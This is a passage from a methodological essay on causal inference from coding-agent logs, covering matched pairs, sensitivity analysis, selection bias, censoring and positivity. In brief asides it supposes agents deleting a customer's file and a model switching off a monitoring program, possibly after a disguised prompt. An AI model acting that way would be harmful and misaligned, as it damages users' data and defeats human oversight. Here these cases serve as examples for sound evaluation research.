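Analysts who can't obtain the full context can randomize an intervention instead. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, include an unobserved "agent state" in their causal diagram but don't try to measure it. Each time a customer-service agent proposes a tool call, such as cancelling an order, their software randomly decides whether a reviewer checks the call before it goes ahead. The agent's state can't influence this random choice, so sequential exchangeability holds by design.

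Sawarni and colleagues also say that ordinary benchmark runs cannot identify the effect of intervening. This is consistent with He and colleagues' work because the two groups study different treatments. Ordinary logs contain many examples of agents choosing between actions, but none of a reviewer stepping in.

Two runs rarely share an exact history, so researchers usually replace the history with a few features, such as the task, the number of errors so far or the share of steps spent searching. This is the most common departure from the proof. But the action also depends on details that those features omit, so the proof's argument for randomness no longer applies.

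Data from He and colleagues suggest how much such details matter. They tried to predict what an agent would turn to next when it moved to something it had not visited before. A predictor that used only the latest tool output had the right answer among its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a predictor based on the links between files in the code. A count of earlier errors would capture little of what the agent had just read. Even in the simpler case of routers, Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to remove confounding.

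### Comparing runs on the same task

A large analysis of CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of 413,278 coding runs, adjusts for only one feature of the history, the task. One of the collection's four parts contains only successful runs, so the analysis compares successes with failures in the other three. Most of its results come from one of those three, which has 77,169 runs on 9,764 tasks, with 58% of the runs succeeding.

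In that part, 3,381 tasks had both passing and failing runs. For each of these tasks, the analysts paired every passing run with every failing run. A pair was informative if only one of the two runs showed a given behaviour. Among the informative pairs, they calculated the share in which the failing run showed the behaviour. That share should be about 50% if the behaviour has no connection with failure.

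When the analysts paired passing and failing runs at random across different tasks, the failing run had more commands 70% of the time. When they paired runs from the same task, it had more commands 53% of the time. Most of the link between activity and failure therefore came from the difficulty of the tasks.

The analysts tested more than 30 behaviours and kept those that had a significant association with failure overall and also exceeded 55% in same-task pairs. Six passed. These are four of them, measured over the first 30% of each run:

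| Behaviour | Informative pairs | Failing run showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited three or more files | 2,428 | 63.7% |
| Repeated an identical command | 6,510 | 59.6% |
| Ran more than five commands that were not tests | 11,369 | 57.5% |
| Used under 40% of its commands for testing | 12,286 | 56.3% |

On average, tests made up 45% of the early commands in passing runs and 36% in failing runs. The gap was smaller in the other two parts of the collection, at 5 and 3 percentage points. Some habits that programmers recommend, such as viewing a file before editing it, were slightly more common in the failing runs. In a first attempt with 2,000 runs, a long initial passage of reasoning seemed to predict failure in 59.5% of pairs, but that figure fell to 51.0% in the full set.

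Economists would recognise this as a fixed-effects design. They would write the outcome of run j on task i as

Y_ij = α_i + βD_ij + e_ij,

where D_ij records the behaviour and α_i stands for everything about the task that stays the same from run to run, including its difficulty and the clarity of the bug report. Comparing two runs on one task cancels α_i, whether or not anyone can measure it. Studies of twins use the same idea to cancel a shared family background.

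In epidemiology, this design is called a matched case-control study, and the percentages convert directly into odds ratios. For editing three or more files, the ratio is 63.7 / 36.3 ≈ 1.75, so on the same task, the odds of editing that many files were about 75% higher in failing runs than in passing ones. For low early testing, the ratio is 1.29.

But fixed effects remove only confounders that stay constant. If the same agent attempts a task repeatedly, every run starts from the same text, so its first action is random, and comparing runs by that action would be a small experiment. By the time the agent edits a third file, however, it has made many choices and the runs have different histories.

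The analysts describe two runs on an issue in a Python project called sepal_ui. Both began by planning, looking at the project folder and reading its introduction. In the successful run, the agent then checked the project's setup, found the tests and ran the failing one. In the failed run, the agent read through the package and searched the code three times without running any test, and later scattered its edits across several files. The scattered editing may have caused the failure, but the agent may have been lost well before its first edit.

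Confusion of this kind could explain the whole result. Suppose that half of the runs on a task become confused. Confused agents edit three or more files early 20% of the time, and the others do so 5% of the time. Confused agents fail 70% of the time and the others 30%, however many files they edit. Then 15.5% of failing runs show scattered editing, compared with 9.5% of passing runs. The failing run is the scattered one in

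(0.155 × 0.905) / (0.155 × 0.905 + 0.845 × 0.095) ≈ 63.6%

of informative pairs. The real figure was 63.7%, and in this example scattered editing does no harm at all.

The analysts also found a dose-response pattern, with the share rising from 58.0% for two or more files to 67.7% for four or more and 71.4% for five or more. This doesn't rule out confounding either, because a more confused agent would probably edit more files.

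They advise having agents stop and reconsider when editing three or more files, but they explain that such an agent "is probably confused about where the bug is". If so, limiting the number of files would leave it just as confused. A prompt to reconsider might still help, but the logs contain no evidence about that, because it is a different treatment from limiting the number of files.

Adding a measure of confusion to a regression would not be enough to remove the confounding, because confusion is both a cause and an effect of scattered editing. A confused agent makes careless edits, which create new errors that can confuse it further. Confusion plays the same role here as the CD4 count, so an analyst who compared only equally confused agents could repeat the mistake that made a harmless drug appear to do eight points of harm.

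### How strong the hidden confounding would have to be

We can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to explain a result.

Paul Rosenbaum developed a version for matched pairs in the 1980s. It supposes that, because of something unrecorded, two runs on the same task may differ in their odds of showing the behaviour by a factor of up to Γ. If the behaviour has no effect, the failing run will be the one that shows it in at most

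Γ / (1 + Γ)

of informative pairs, apart from chance. With no hidden confounding, Γ is 1 and the limit is 50%. A Γ of about 1.75 gives 63.7%, enough to account for the result on scattered editing. For low early testing, 1.29 is enough. Allowing for sampling error would lower both thresholds a little.

These limits describe the worst case, in which the hidden factor almost completely determines which run fails. In the example above, confusion predicted failure less strongly, so it had to multiply the odds of scattered editing by 4.75 to produce the same percentage.

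The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, treats the two links symmetrically. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A hidden factor could explain away the association if its risk ratios with the behaviour and with the outcome were both at least E, the E-value. One can be smaller if the other is larger. Because failure is common in these data, the square root of the odds ratio is a standard approximation to the risk ratio. For scattered editing, this gives a risk ratio of about 1.32 and an E-value of about 2. For low early testing, the E-value is about 1.5. By comparison, smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by roughly 10, which gives an E-value of nearly 20.

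Losing track of a bug could plausibly double an agent's chance of failure, and agents that scatter their edits could plausibly be twice as likely as others to have lost track. The CoderForge associations therefore help predict which runs will fail, but they are weak evidence that changing the behaviour would make those runs succeed. Reporting an E-value with each result would have made this clear. Frauen and colleagues say that adapting sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models is still largely an open question.

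Sensitivity analysis can't show whether a hidden confounder exists, but replay could. An evaluator could restart each scattered run from just before its edits began to spread, restart its partner from a similar point, and estimate each run's chance of success from there. If the failing runs already had much worse chances, the later edits can't have caused that part of the gap. Eight restarts per run would give only a rough estimate for any single pair, but a much more precise average across all 2,428 pairs. Replaying 1,901 continuations took He and colleagues 12.7 hours. At that speed, the check would take about 260 hours, and probably longer for agents that edit code and run tests.

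## Selection bias from finished and successful runs

We can treat an agent's next action as effectively random once we fix the history, but only if the analysis uses nothing that came after the action. People who study failures usually break this rule by picking out the failed runs, reading them to the end and looking for the step that went wrong. Even a behaviour chosen by coin toss can then appear to cause harm.

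In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) trace selection bias to restricting a study by a collider, which here means a variable that both the treatment (or a cause of it) and the outcome (or a cause of it) influence. In one example, a gene and smoking both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among heart patients, people without the gene are more likely to smoke than people with it, because something other than the gene must have caused their disease.

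Randomising the treatment removes confounding but not selection bias, because the selection happens afterwards.

A hypothetical safety team wants to know why agents sometimes delete a customer's file. It has 1,000 runs, and half the agents were randomly assigned to test first. Agents delete a file in 20% of runs whether or not they test first, and a deletion always makes the run fail. Among runs without a deletion, testing first reduces the failure rate from 75% to 25%.

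| | Runs | Runs with a deletion | Failed runs | Share of failed runs with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested first | 500 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Did not | 500 | 100 | 400 | 25% |

Testing first has no effect on deletions, but a team that reads only the failed runs will conclude that it doubles the risk of one. Deletions make up a larger share of the failures after testing only because testing prevented many other kinds of failure. The team could correct this mistake by looking at all 1,000 runs, but not by reading more failed ones.

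Choosing runs by their outcome is sometimes harmless. If failure itself is the outcome under study, an analyst can keep every failed run and a random tenth of the successful ones without changing the odds ratio. The choice causes bias when it also depends on something the behaviour affects, such as the number of steps. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, deliberately sought long successes and short failures for one of its parts, because successful runs tend to have fewer steps and a judge could otherwise score well by counting them. In a study of behaviour, those runs would make whatever takes many steps seem to cause success.

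### Judges who know how the run ended

Many evaluators ask a language model to read a run and name the step at fault. He et al. tested how much the answer depends on what the judge is shown. Using the same judge model and instructions, they gave it either the whole run with its outcome or the first 60% without the outcome. On average, the judge chose a step 75% of the way through the run when given the full version and 21% of the way through when given the shorter one. The full version moved the chosen step later in 59 of 70 runs and left it unchanged in 10, with an average shift of 53.7% of the run's length. The shift appeared with all three judge models tested on the same 23 runs, with averages from 39% to 53%.

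He and colleagues attribute this to collider bias, since the step being judged affects both the later steps and the outcome. They had dropped an earlier design that cut each run just before the step their replays had picked, because the cut would have changed which step was blamed even if hindsight had no influence.

The 60% limit has a milder form of the same flaw. A judge can't name a step it hasn't seen, even if the real mistake is there. A judge that chose at random would average 30% of the way through the run in the short version and 50% in the full one, a shift of 0.2. The actual shift was much larger, but the choices of a judge that rightly preferred late steps could also shift by more than 0.2. A cleaner test would show the judge the whole run and let it choose only from the first 60%. It would also hide the outcome separately from the later steps, to show which of the two affects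 the judge's choice. Only 19 of the 70 runs had failed, so the experiment provides less evidence about failures than its size suggests.

Conditioning on a run's outcome is sometimes appropriate. The probability of necessity, for example, concerns a run that has already failed. But a developer deciding what an agent should do at step 12 needs to know the effect of that step given only what came before it.

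In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted 47 failed coding runs from many points, about 331 times per run, to measure how the chance of success changed over each run. These measurements can be used to check whether judges pick the right step. Four judge models had read the same runs in full and named 162 steps as the first mistake. Of these, 67 came before the interval containing the largest drop in the chance of success, 88 came after it, and only 7 fell within it.

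Reading the whole run evidently doesn't push every judge towards choosing a late step. The two newest judges typically chose a step 23% of the way through the run, while the medians for the two older ones were 39% and 47%.

The small number of direct hits means little, because Shen and colleagues found in simulations that their method locates the exact step only 28% of the time. It is more telling that the measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 labels. Some small drops may have gone unnoticed, since the standard error can reach 18 percentage points with 16 restarts on each side of a step.

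The two newest judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in. An evaluator who showed these judges only failed runs would never learn this. If a judge finds a mistake in most successful runs too, the mistake it finds in a failed run is weak evidence about why that run failed.

### Longer runs have more time to show any behaviour

Researchers first noticed a related problem in studies of how long patients survive. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of aspirin after cancer surgery that counts patients as users if they collected at least three prescriptions. If that takes a year, everyone in the aspirin group must have survived for at least a year, so the group will have lower mortality even if aspirin does nothing. Epidemiologists call this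 period of guaranteed survival "immortal time".

The same bias affects comparisons of short and long courses of a drug. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) illustrates it with breast cancer patients who took a treatment for two or five years. Only patients who stay well for five years can complete five years of treatment, so the longer course looks better even when both courses work equally well.

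With agents, the bias usually runs in the opposite direction. Living longer is a good outcome for a patient, but *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* found that a long run is often a bad sign. An agent stops once it has solved its task, while a stuck agent keeps going and has more chances to show almost any behaviour.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of showing some irrelevant habit at each step. A run of 20 steps will show it with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, and a run of 40 steps with probability 87%. If successful runs take 20 steps and failed runs take 40, and each successful run is paired with a failed one, then the failed run will be the one with the habit in 79% of the pairs where only one run shows it.

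This may explain why the CoderForge analysts found some recommended practices more often in failing than in successful runs on the same task. In informative pairs, the failing run was the one that viewed a file before editing it 51.8% of the time, searched before editing 52.5% of the time, and ran tests between edits 55.1% of the time. The analysts advised developers not to force such habits on agents.

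But they also suggested that failing agents work for longer and so show these patterns more often by chance. If half of the successful runs show a habit, and each step has the same chance of showing it, failing runs need to be only 5% longer to produce the figure of 51.8% and 16% longer to produce 55.1%. The results therefore give no good reason to think viewing a file first is harmful, or even useless.

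The analysts' main findings use only the first 30% of each run. This doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the length of that window depends on when the run ends. Suppose the agent edits a third file at step 20 in two runs on the same task. One run succeeds at step 50, so its window closes at step 15. The other gets stuck and stops at step 100, so its window closes at step 30. Only the failing run counts as having scattered edits early on, although the third file was edited at the same step in both.

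The analysts also expected a quick first edit to help, and defined it as one within the first 15% of the run. But in 57.2% of informative pairs, the failing run was the one with the quick first edit. The definition depends on run length, so a first edit at step 9 counts as quick in a run of 100 steps but not in a run of 50.

Windows of unequal length could even produce the dose-response pattern for scattered edits. As a rough model, suppose that agents start editing new files at the same low, steady rate in passing and failing runs. The chance of reaching m files within the window then grows roughly as the m-th power of the window's length. If failing runs are 20% longer, they are about 1.2ᵐ times as likely to reach m files.

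| Files edited early | Share of pairs in which the failing run showed it | Share predicted by windows 20% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| 3 or more | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| 4 or more | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| 5 or more | 71.4% | 71.3% |

The 20% is an assumption that fits these figures, and the analysts do not report how much longer failing runs were on the same task. Hidden confusion could also explain the pattern. But this model matches the data closely even though it assumes scattered editing does no harm. Someone should repeat the analysis with a fixed number of steps before developers act on it.

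The share of early commands that run tests is less vulnerable because, as a proportion, it does not automatically grow with the window. But a longer window includes later work, during which an agent may test more or less than at the start. A monitor also cannot apply any rule about the first 30% to a run that is still going.

Comparing failure rates hour by hour can also make agents seem more reliable as they get further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. Overall, 30% of runs fail in the first hour. Most of the surviving runs are on the safer tasks, so 24% of the surviving runs fail in the second hour and 19% of the remainder fail in the third. The overall failure rate falls even though the risk on each task stays constant.

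Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk of failure, can exactly produce a standard curve relating an agent's success to task length, if the curve is shallow enough. Running each task more than once helps to test this explanation, because if tasks differ greatly in risk, two runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. Even then, Zhao has to assume that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task made of the same steps. That assumption failed in four experiments with two open models, because asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared.

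### Runs that never reach the analyst

Many collections leave out a large share of attempted runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) should have had 5,040 runs, but 1,197 crashed or never finished. The study then kept only tasks with runs from all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, which left 1,794 runs. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) lost runs to timeouts and unstable software, then kept only high-scoring runs with fewer than 32,768 tokens. *SWE-Master* (2026) discarded every failed run and every task that the agent always or never solved.

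Such filters can make sense for training a model, but the survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that they can also remove the failed installations and abandoned repairs from which a model might learn to recover.

Whether a missing run causes bias depends on why it is missing. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reduces 345,667 runs to 27,803 and records a reason for each exclusion. The researchers excluded the largest group, 151,944 runs, by capping the number from each combination of model, task and scaffold and sampling within it. This changes the mix of runs but not the comparison within a combination. They excluded another 21,820 runs that had fewer than five steps they could label. These exclusions are a greater concern, since a run may be that short because the agent immediately solved the task or gave up.

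An agent's own actions can cause a crash. Shen and colleagues excluded 178 restarts, mostly because a process had used too much memory, and replaced them with new ones. Most of the excluded restarts came from one task, where the wrong fix an agent would naturally try creates an endless loop. Replacing those restarts could only raise the measured chance of success.

Analysts must decide whether a run that was cut off counts as a failure or has a missing outcome. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* gave agents up to 100 steps per task. If the limit is part of the task, an agent that reaches it without a solution has failed, and the run should stay in the data as a failure. If the run stopped because a server went down for unrelated reasons, its outcome is missing, and epidemiologists would call the observation censored.

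### Correcting for the missing runs

One correction, called inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, gives extra weight to the recorded runs that most resemble the missing ones. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins give the example of four similar women in a study, three of whom drop out. The remaining woman had a one-in-four chance of staying, so she gets a weight of four, the inverse of that chance.

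In a hypothetical set of 400 runs, half are on easy tasks and half on hard ones. A coin toss assigns half of the agents at each level to test first. Agents succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, whether or not they test first. But testing takes time, and an unreliable server loses half of the hard test-first runs. Of the 150 test-first runs that remain, 110 succeeded, or 73%. Of the other 200 runs, 130 succeeded, or 65%, so testing seems to raise the success rate by 8 percentage points. Counting each remaining hard test-first run twice gives that group 130 successes out of 200, which removes the false effect.

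The correction works only if the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the recorded runs they resemble. Here, the server must have lost runs at random among the hard runs in which the agent tested first. If it mostly lost runs in which the agent was stuck, the weights should also depend on signs of being stuck, such as the number of errors before the connection broke. Developers can often do better by restarting a broken run from its last recorded step, which researchers cannot do with a patient who has left a study.

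Weighting cannot make up for runs that had no chance of appearing in the data. If the server had lost every hard run that tested first, none of those runs would be left to count twice.

James Heckman's correction for self-selected samples addresses a harder case, in which unmeasured factors influence both whether a run is on record and how well it went. It uses two equations:

- a run is on record if Zγ + u > 0
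- its score is Y = Xβ + e

X contains the behaviour and other things that affect the score, and Z contains everything that affects whether the run is on record. The errors u and e stand for unmeasured influences, and the method assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If e has standard deviation σ, the average score among recorded runs is

E[Y | X, Z, on record] = Xβ + ρσλ(Zγ).

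The function λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability. It is large for runs that were unlikely to be on record. The analyst estimates λ from the first equation and adds it to the regression for the score. This removes the bias if the assumptions hold. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the analyst must use a related model with two yes-or-no equations.

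In practice, Z needs to include a variable that affects whether a run is on record but is otherwise unrelated to its score. In studies of women's wages, economists have used the number of young children, assuming that it affects whether a woman takes a job but not the wage employers would offer her. Without such a variable, the method relies on the curvature of λ. But λ is close to a straight line over much of its range, so its effect is hard to distinguish from the effects of X, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of normal errors.

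A storage fault that erased finished runs at random would be a good choice of variable for agents, because it would affect whether a run is recorded but not whether it succeeds. Task difficulty would not work because it also affects success. A fault in the server that runs the agent is doubtful, since it might slow the agent down before erasing the record.

Both corrections also need a list of all attempted runs, including at least the task and behaviour for the missing ones. Without this list, an analyst can't estimate which kinds of run were likely to go missing. Most public datasets contain only the runs that survived.

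Neither correction can rescue a dataset that contains only successes, because whether a run is on record is then the same thing as the outcome. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and agents tested first in 60% of the successful runs. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | tested) = P(tested | success) × P(success) / P(tested).

Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed, and the agent tested first in 60% of the successful ones. If it tested first in half of all attempts, its success rate is 60% with testing and 40% without. If it tested first in 70% of all attempts, its success rate is 43% with testing and 67% without. The successful runs look the same in both cases, so they can't show whether testing goes with success or failure.

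The only solution is to log the failures as well. For this calculation, the developer needs just one line per attempt, giving the task, the model, the outcome and the behaviours of interest. Answering questions that nobody thought of in advance requires the full record.

Excluding tasks that agents always or never solve causes a different problem, since it changes which tasks the estimate describes. In Shen and colleagues' study, the agent tried each of 150 tasks eight times and solved only 21 of them between two and six times. An effect of 10 percentage points on those 21 tasks would average 1.4 points across all 150 if the other tasks were unaffected.

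### Starting every comparison at the same step

To remedy immortal time, Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, advise analysts to imitate a particular randomised experiment, the target trial. The analyst first writes down who could join the trial, which strategies it would compare, when follow-up would start and what would count as the outcome, then applies the same rules to the records. In a real trial, a patient becomes eligible, is assigned a strategy and starts follow-up at the same moment. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues trace immortal time and similar biases to analyses that separate these events.

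For coding agents, follow-up could start at the first step of each run on a task. The two strategies compared might be running a test within the first 10 steps and running none in those steps. The 10-step limit is the same for every run, whatever its length.

An agent that solves the task at step 6 without testing is consistent with both strategies, testing by step 10 and not testing by then, because it still had four steps in which to test. Counting it as a run without testing would put all such quick successes in the no-testing group. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues recommend making two copies of each run, assigning one to each strategy, and keeping each copy in the analysis until the run departs from that copy's strategy. If the agent tests at step 4, the no-testing copy drops out there. If it reaches the end of step 10 without testing, the testing copy drops out. Both copies of the run that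 succeeded at step 6 stay in, because that run departed from neither strategy.

Fixing the starting point removes immortal time but not confounding. Dropping copies is a form of censoring, so the analysis needs the weights described above. The weights have to account for what the agent has already seen, since an error it has just read may lead it to test.

A simpler version classifies runs by what happened in their first 10 steps and compares only those still going at step 10. This is reasonable if hardly any runs end before that. If many do, and testing affects which ones do, the comparison again selects runs by a consequence of the behaviour.

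In *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies* (2023), Neil Pearce and colleagues argue that imitating a trial suits some problems but that other approaches can be more valid for others. Agent developers can often run the actual trial, so imitating one makes most sense for work that nobody can repeat, such as sessions with real customers or runs by a model that its developer has withdrawn.

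## Where language actions lack a comparison

Adjusting for history, weighting for missing runs and starting every comparison at the same step all require runs in which the agent did one thing and comparable runs in which it did the other. If the agent always does the same thing in some situation, the log has no runs to compare with. The assumption that this doesn't happen is called positivity, or overlap. For agents, He and colleagues call it "the binding constraint in practice".

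### Structural and practical violations

Formally, positivity requires

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

for every option a under comparison and all circumstances x that occur in the population, where X is whatever the analyst adjusts for. Many estimators need a stricter version, in which this probability, the propensity, stays at least some fixed distance η from both 0 and 1.

*Positivity in Practice* (Daniel Westreich and Stephen Cole, 2010) discusses structural and practical violations of positivity. In a structural violation, some members of the population cannot receive one of the options. A study of how pregnancy affects heart disease among everyone in the United States would have this problem, because many people cannot become pregnant. In a practical violation, the option is possible but so rare that the sample contains few or no cases. Petersen, Porter and colleagues reported in *Diagnosing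 and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (2010) that such sparse data can increase bias without increasing variance, so a narrow confidence interval does not show that the bias is small.

The data often can't show which type of violation has occurred. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) presents a sample of 246 people in which all 15 members of one subgroup received the treatment. Perhaps nobody in that subgroup could have gone untreated. Or perhaps each member had a 1% chance of going untreated, in which case all 15 would still be treated 86% of the time. A larger sample would eventually include untreated members in the second case, but not in the first.

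Software can hide the fact that a group is missing. A simple regression on these data fills in the missing group by assuming that the two variables defining the subgroups act separately. Zivich and colleagues also tried a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method that sorts people into small groups. When each group had to contain at least 10 people, its estimates were close to the regression's. With a minimum of five, it could estimate a probability of zero, which made the weighting formula divide by zero, an error that would alert the analyst to the problem.

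When the violation is structural, a model that fits the data perfectly can still be badly wrong about the missing option. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* has an example in which each person starts with a score of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and treatment adds 1. Nobody in the data receives the treatment. One formula predicts the starting score for untreated people and 0 for treated people. It matches every record but predicts an average score of 0 if everyone were treated, when the true average would be 1.5.

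Researchers often don't check for positivity. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies, of which 54 neither mentioned positivity nor tested for violations. People who study agents have less reason to skip this check, since they can often read the list of available tools, look up the sampling settings and restart the agent from the same point many times.

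### How an agent runs out of alternatives

Exact wording almost never repeats. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of the 50 tokens in a step had an 80% chance of being chosen, that exact step would have a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. On 7,616 steps, He and colleagues tried to predict the agent's next target. The agent wrote a new search query on 21.6% of steps, and the predictor's top three guesses included that query only 2.9% of the time.

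Still, none of those texts is impossible, because a language model gives every token some positive probability. Sampling settings can make some of them impossible. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 22%, 5% and 3%, and p is 0.9, only the first two can occur, which turns a practical violation into a structural one.

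Temperature has a similar effect. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5% at a temperature of 1, the less likely one falls to 0.3% at 0.5 and to about 4 in 10 million at 0.2. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Evaluators often choose zero to make their results reproducible, but this removes the variation that a causal comparison needs. Rounding differences on the server may still make some runs diverge, but nobody controls or records those differences.

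The history can also leave the agent with only one sensible action. An agent that has just read "file not found" will nearly always look for the file. In He and colleagues' experiment, about 50 files came up in an average run, and the agent visited six or seven of them. Of the new items it turned to, 69% had appeared in earlier tool output. Most files in a large project therefore have almost no chance of being opened next, and the exceptions depend on what the agent has just read.

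Safety training removes whole classes of action. If a model has learned never to switch off a monitoring program, its ordinary logs contain no examples of what happens after it does, which is a serious gap when that harmful action is the one being studied. The few exceptions may follow unusual histories, such as a prompt that disguises the request, with no ordinary runs to compare them to. Logs from a less cautious model would contain the action, but using them means assuming that both models would behave the same way afterwards.

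### Ten decision points in three runs

He and colleagues measured directly how much an agent's next action varies. They restarted the agent four to six times from each of 10 points in three runs, and sorted its next actions by the tool it used and the file it aimed at. They then calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of restarts in which the agent chose an action of class c. Entropy is zero if every restart gave the same class of action.

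| Software the agent was working on | Steps in the run | Entropy at each point, earliest first |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 16 | 0, 1.04, 1.04 |
| Astropy, bug 1 | 29 | 0, 0.56, 0.56, 0 |
| Astropy, bug 2 | 8 | 0.45, 0, 0 |

With four restarts, an entropy of 0.56 means three agreed and one differed, and 1.04 means two agreed and the other two differed from them and from each other.

The action varied at 5 of the 10 points, and each of the three runs had some points where it varied and some where it didn't. An analyst therefore can't assume from one step that overlap is present, or absent, throughout a run. With only 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the share that vary would be 19% to 81% even if the points were independent, and points from the same run probably aren't.

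He and colleagues describe 50% as an upper bound on how often logs alone could identify a step's effect, because they counted any variation at all as overlap. But their few restarts could have missed some variation. If four restarts all produce the same action, the other actions could still have a combined probability of up to 53%, using a 95% confidence bound, or up to 39% with six restarts. Some of the five points that looked fixed may therefore have varied.

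High entropy doesn't guarantee overlap for the comparison of interest. An agent might open any of three files at some point but have no chance of running a test there. To study testing, the evaluator needs the probabilities of testing and of the alternative. That takes dozens of restarts or access to the model's token probabilities, which He and colleagues did not have in their main experiment.

### More history, less overlap

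Anyone who has only logs must decide how much of the history to adjust for. Consider an invented agent that has reached step 10 of a task and will next either run a test or edit the code:

| The analyst adjusts for | Chance of testing next | Runs needed, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 50% | 1 |
| The task and whether the last output was an error | 80% or 20% | 1.6 |
| Everything the model has read | 98% or 2% | 12.8 |

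The last column is based on the lowest variance that standard estimators can achieve without assuming a particular form for the outcomes. If the outcome variance and the effect are both constant, this lowest variance is proportional to 1/e + 1/(1 − e), where e is the propensity. The analysis in the top row has by far the best overlap, but it is also the most exposed to confounding.

Statisticians used to worry less about this than about missing confounders, and often advised adjusting for as much as possible. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, prove that strict overlap becomes a very demanding assumption as the number of adjustment variables grows. Suppose half of the runs show the behaviour, and the analyst adjusts for p unrelated features of the history, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If every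 propensity is between η and 1 − η, the average difference between the groups' means can be at most

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p.

For propensities between 10% and 90%, this limit is 0.84 standard deviations with 10 features, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. So with enough features, the two groups must already be nearly balanced on the average feature. The limit is looser when the features are strongly correlated, as many text features are. Even so, the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the condition a strong requirement when there are many variables.

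The length of a run matters for the same reason. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well the available information separates two groups. With equal groups and propensities between 10% and 90%, it can't exceed 1.76, however long the history. If each recorded step added 0.05, 36 steps would exceed that limit.

D'Amour and colleagues also show that if every propensity is between η and 1 − η, no classifier can predict the behaviour from the history with an accuracy above 1 − η. This gives a practical test, because a classifier that is right 99% of the time on new runs would show that some propensities are below 2% or above 98%.

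A common response is trimming, which means dropping the runs with extreme propensities. If an analyst keeps only runs with propensities between η and 1 − η, the share kept is at most (1 − accuracy)/η. With a 99% accurate classifier and η = 0.1, the analyst must drop at least nine runs in ten. The estimate then describes only the remaining runs, and it may be a poor guide to the dropped ones unless the effect is the same everywhere.

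It helps to know which runs lack a comparison. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree to identify such cases. The tree repeatedly splits the data on the variable that differs most between the treated and untreated groups, marks the final subgroups that lack overlap and gives no estimate for them. For agents, the output might be a rule such as "no estimate for runs with more than five errors and no test files", which a developer can understand more easily than a list of extreme propensities.

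Overlap can also appear where there is none. Suppose one model always runs a test after an error and another never does. In their combined log, tests follow half of all errors, which is the ideal share for a comparison. However, any difference in outcome could be due to the model, and controlling for the model leaves nothing to compare. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* simulates a similar problem among patients in poor health. Each has a hidden disposition towards treatment, and those above a cutoff always receive it, while the others may or may not.

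One advantage with agents is that a model's choice is random given its full input and settings, so adjusting for further details from before the step can't make overlap worse.

This also allows comparisons even though no two histories match. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if adjusting for a set of variables removes confounding, adjusting for the propensity alone does too. Here the propensity is the model's probability of testing at a given step. An analyst who knew it could take the steps where it was about 60% and compare runs that tested with runs that didn't, even if their histories had little else in common. The result would be an average effect for those histories. Where the probability is 0 or 1, no comparison is possible because the model always makes the same choice.

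Analysts can also widen the behaviour. In the invented example below, the agent has just read an error message:

| Behaviour | Chance of occurring next |
|---|---|
| One exact test command | 0.1% |
| Any command that runs the test exposing the bug | 12% |
| Any command that runs a test | 40% |

The widest definition gives the most overlap, but it combines commands that may have very different effects. If B is the set of commands that count as testing and h is the full history, the average outcome after testing is

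E[Y | h, B] = Σ P(a | h)/P(B | h) × E[Y(a) | h],

where the sum covers every command a in B. This is a genuine causal quantity: the success rate if someone made this model run a test and let it choose which one. But the weights depend on this model and this history, so the result may not carry over to another model.

Replacing the full history with a few features makes this worse. An agent that understands the bug may choose the right test and then write the right fix, so the mixture of commands inside B becomes confounded too. Grouping commands can even remove overlap. If an agent chooses between two searches and the analyst labels both "search", then "search" has a probability of 100%.

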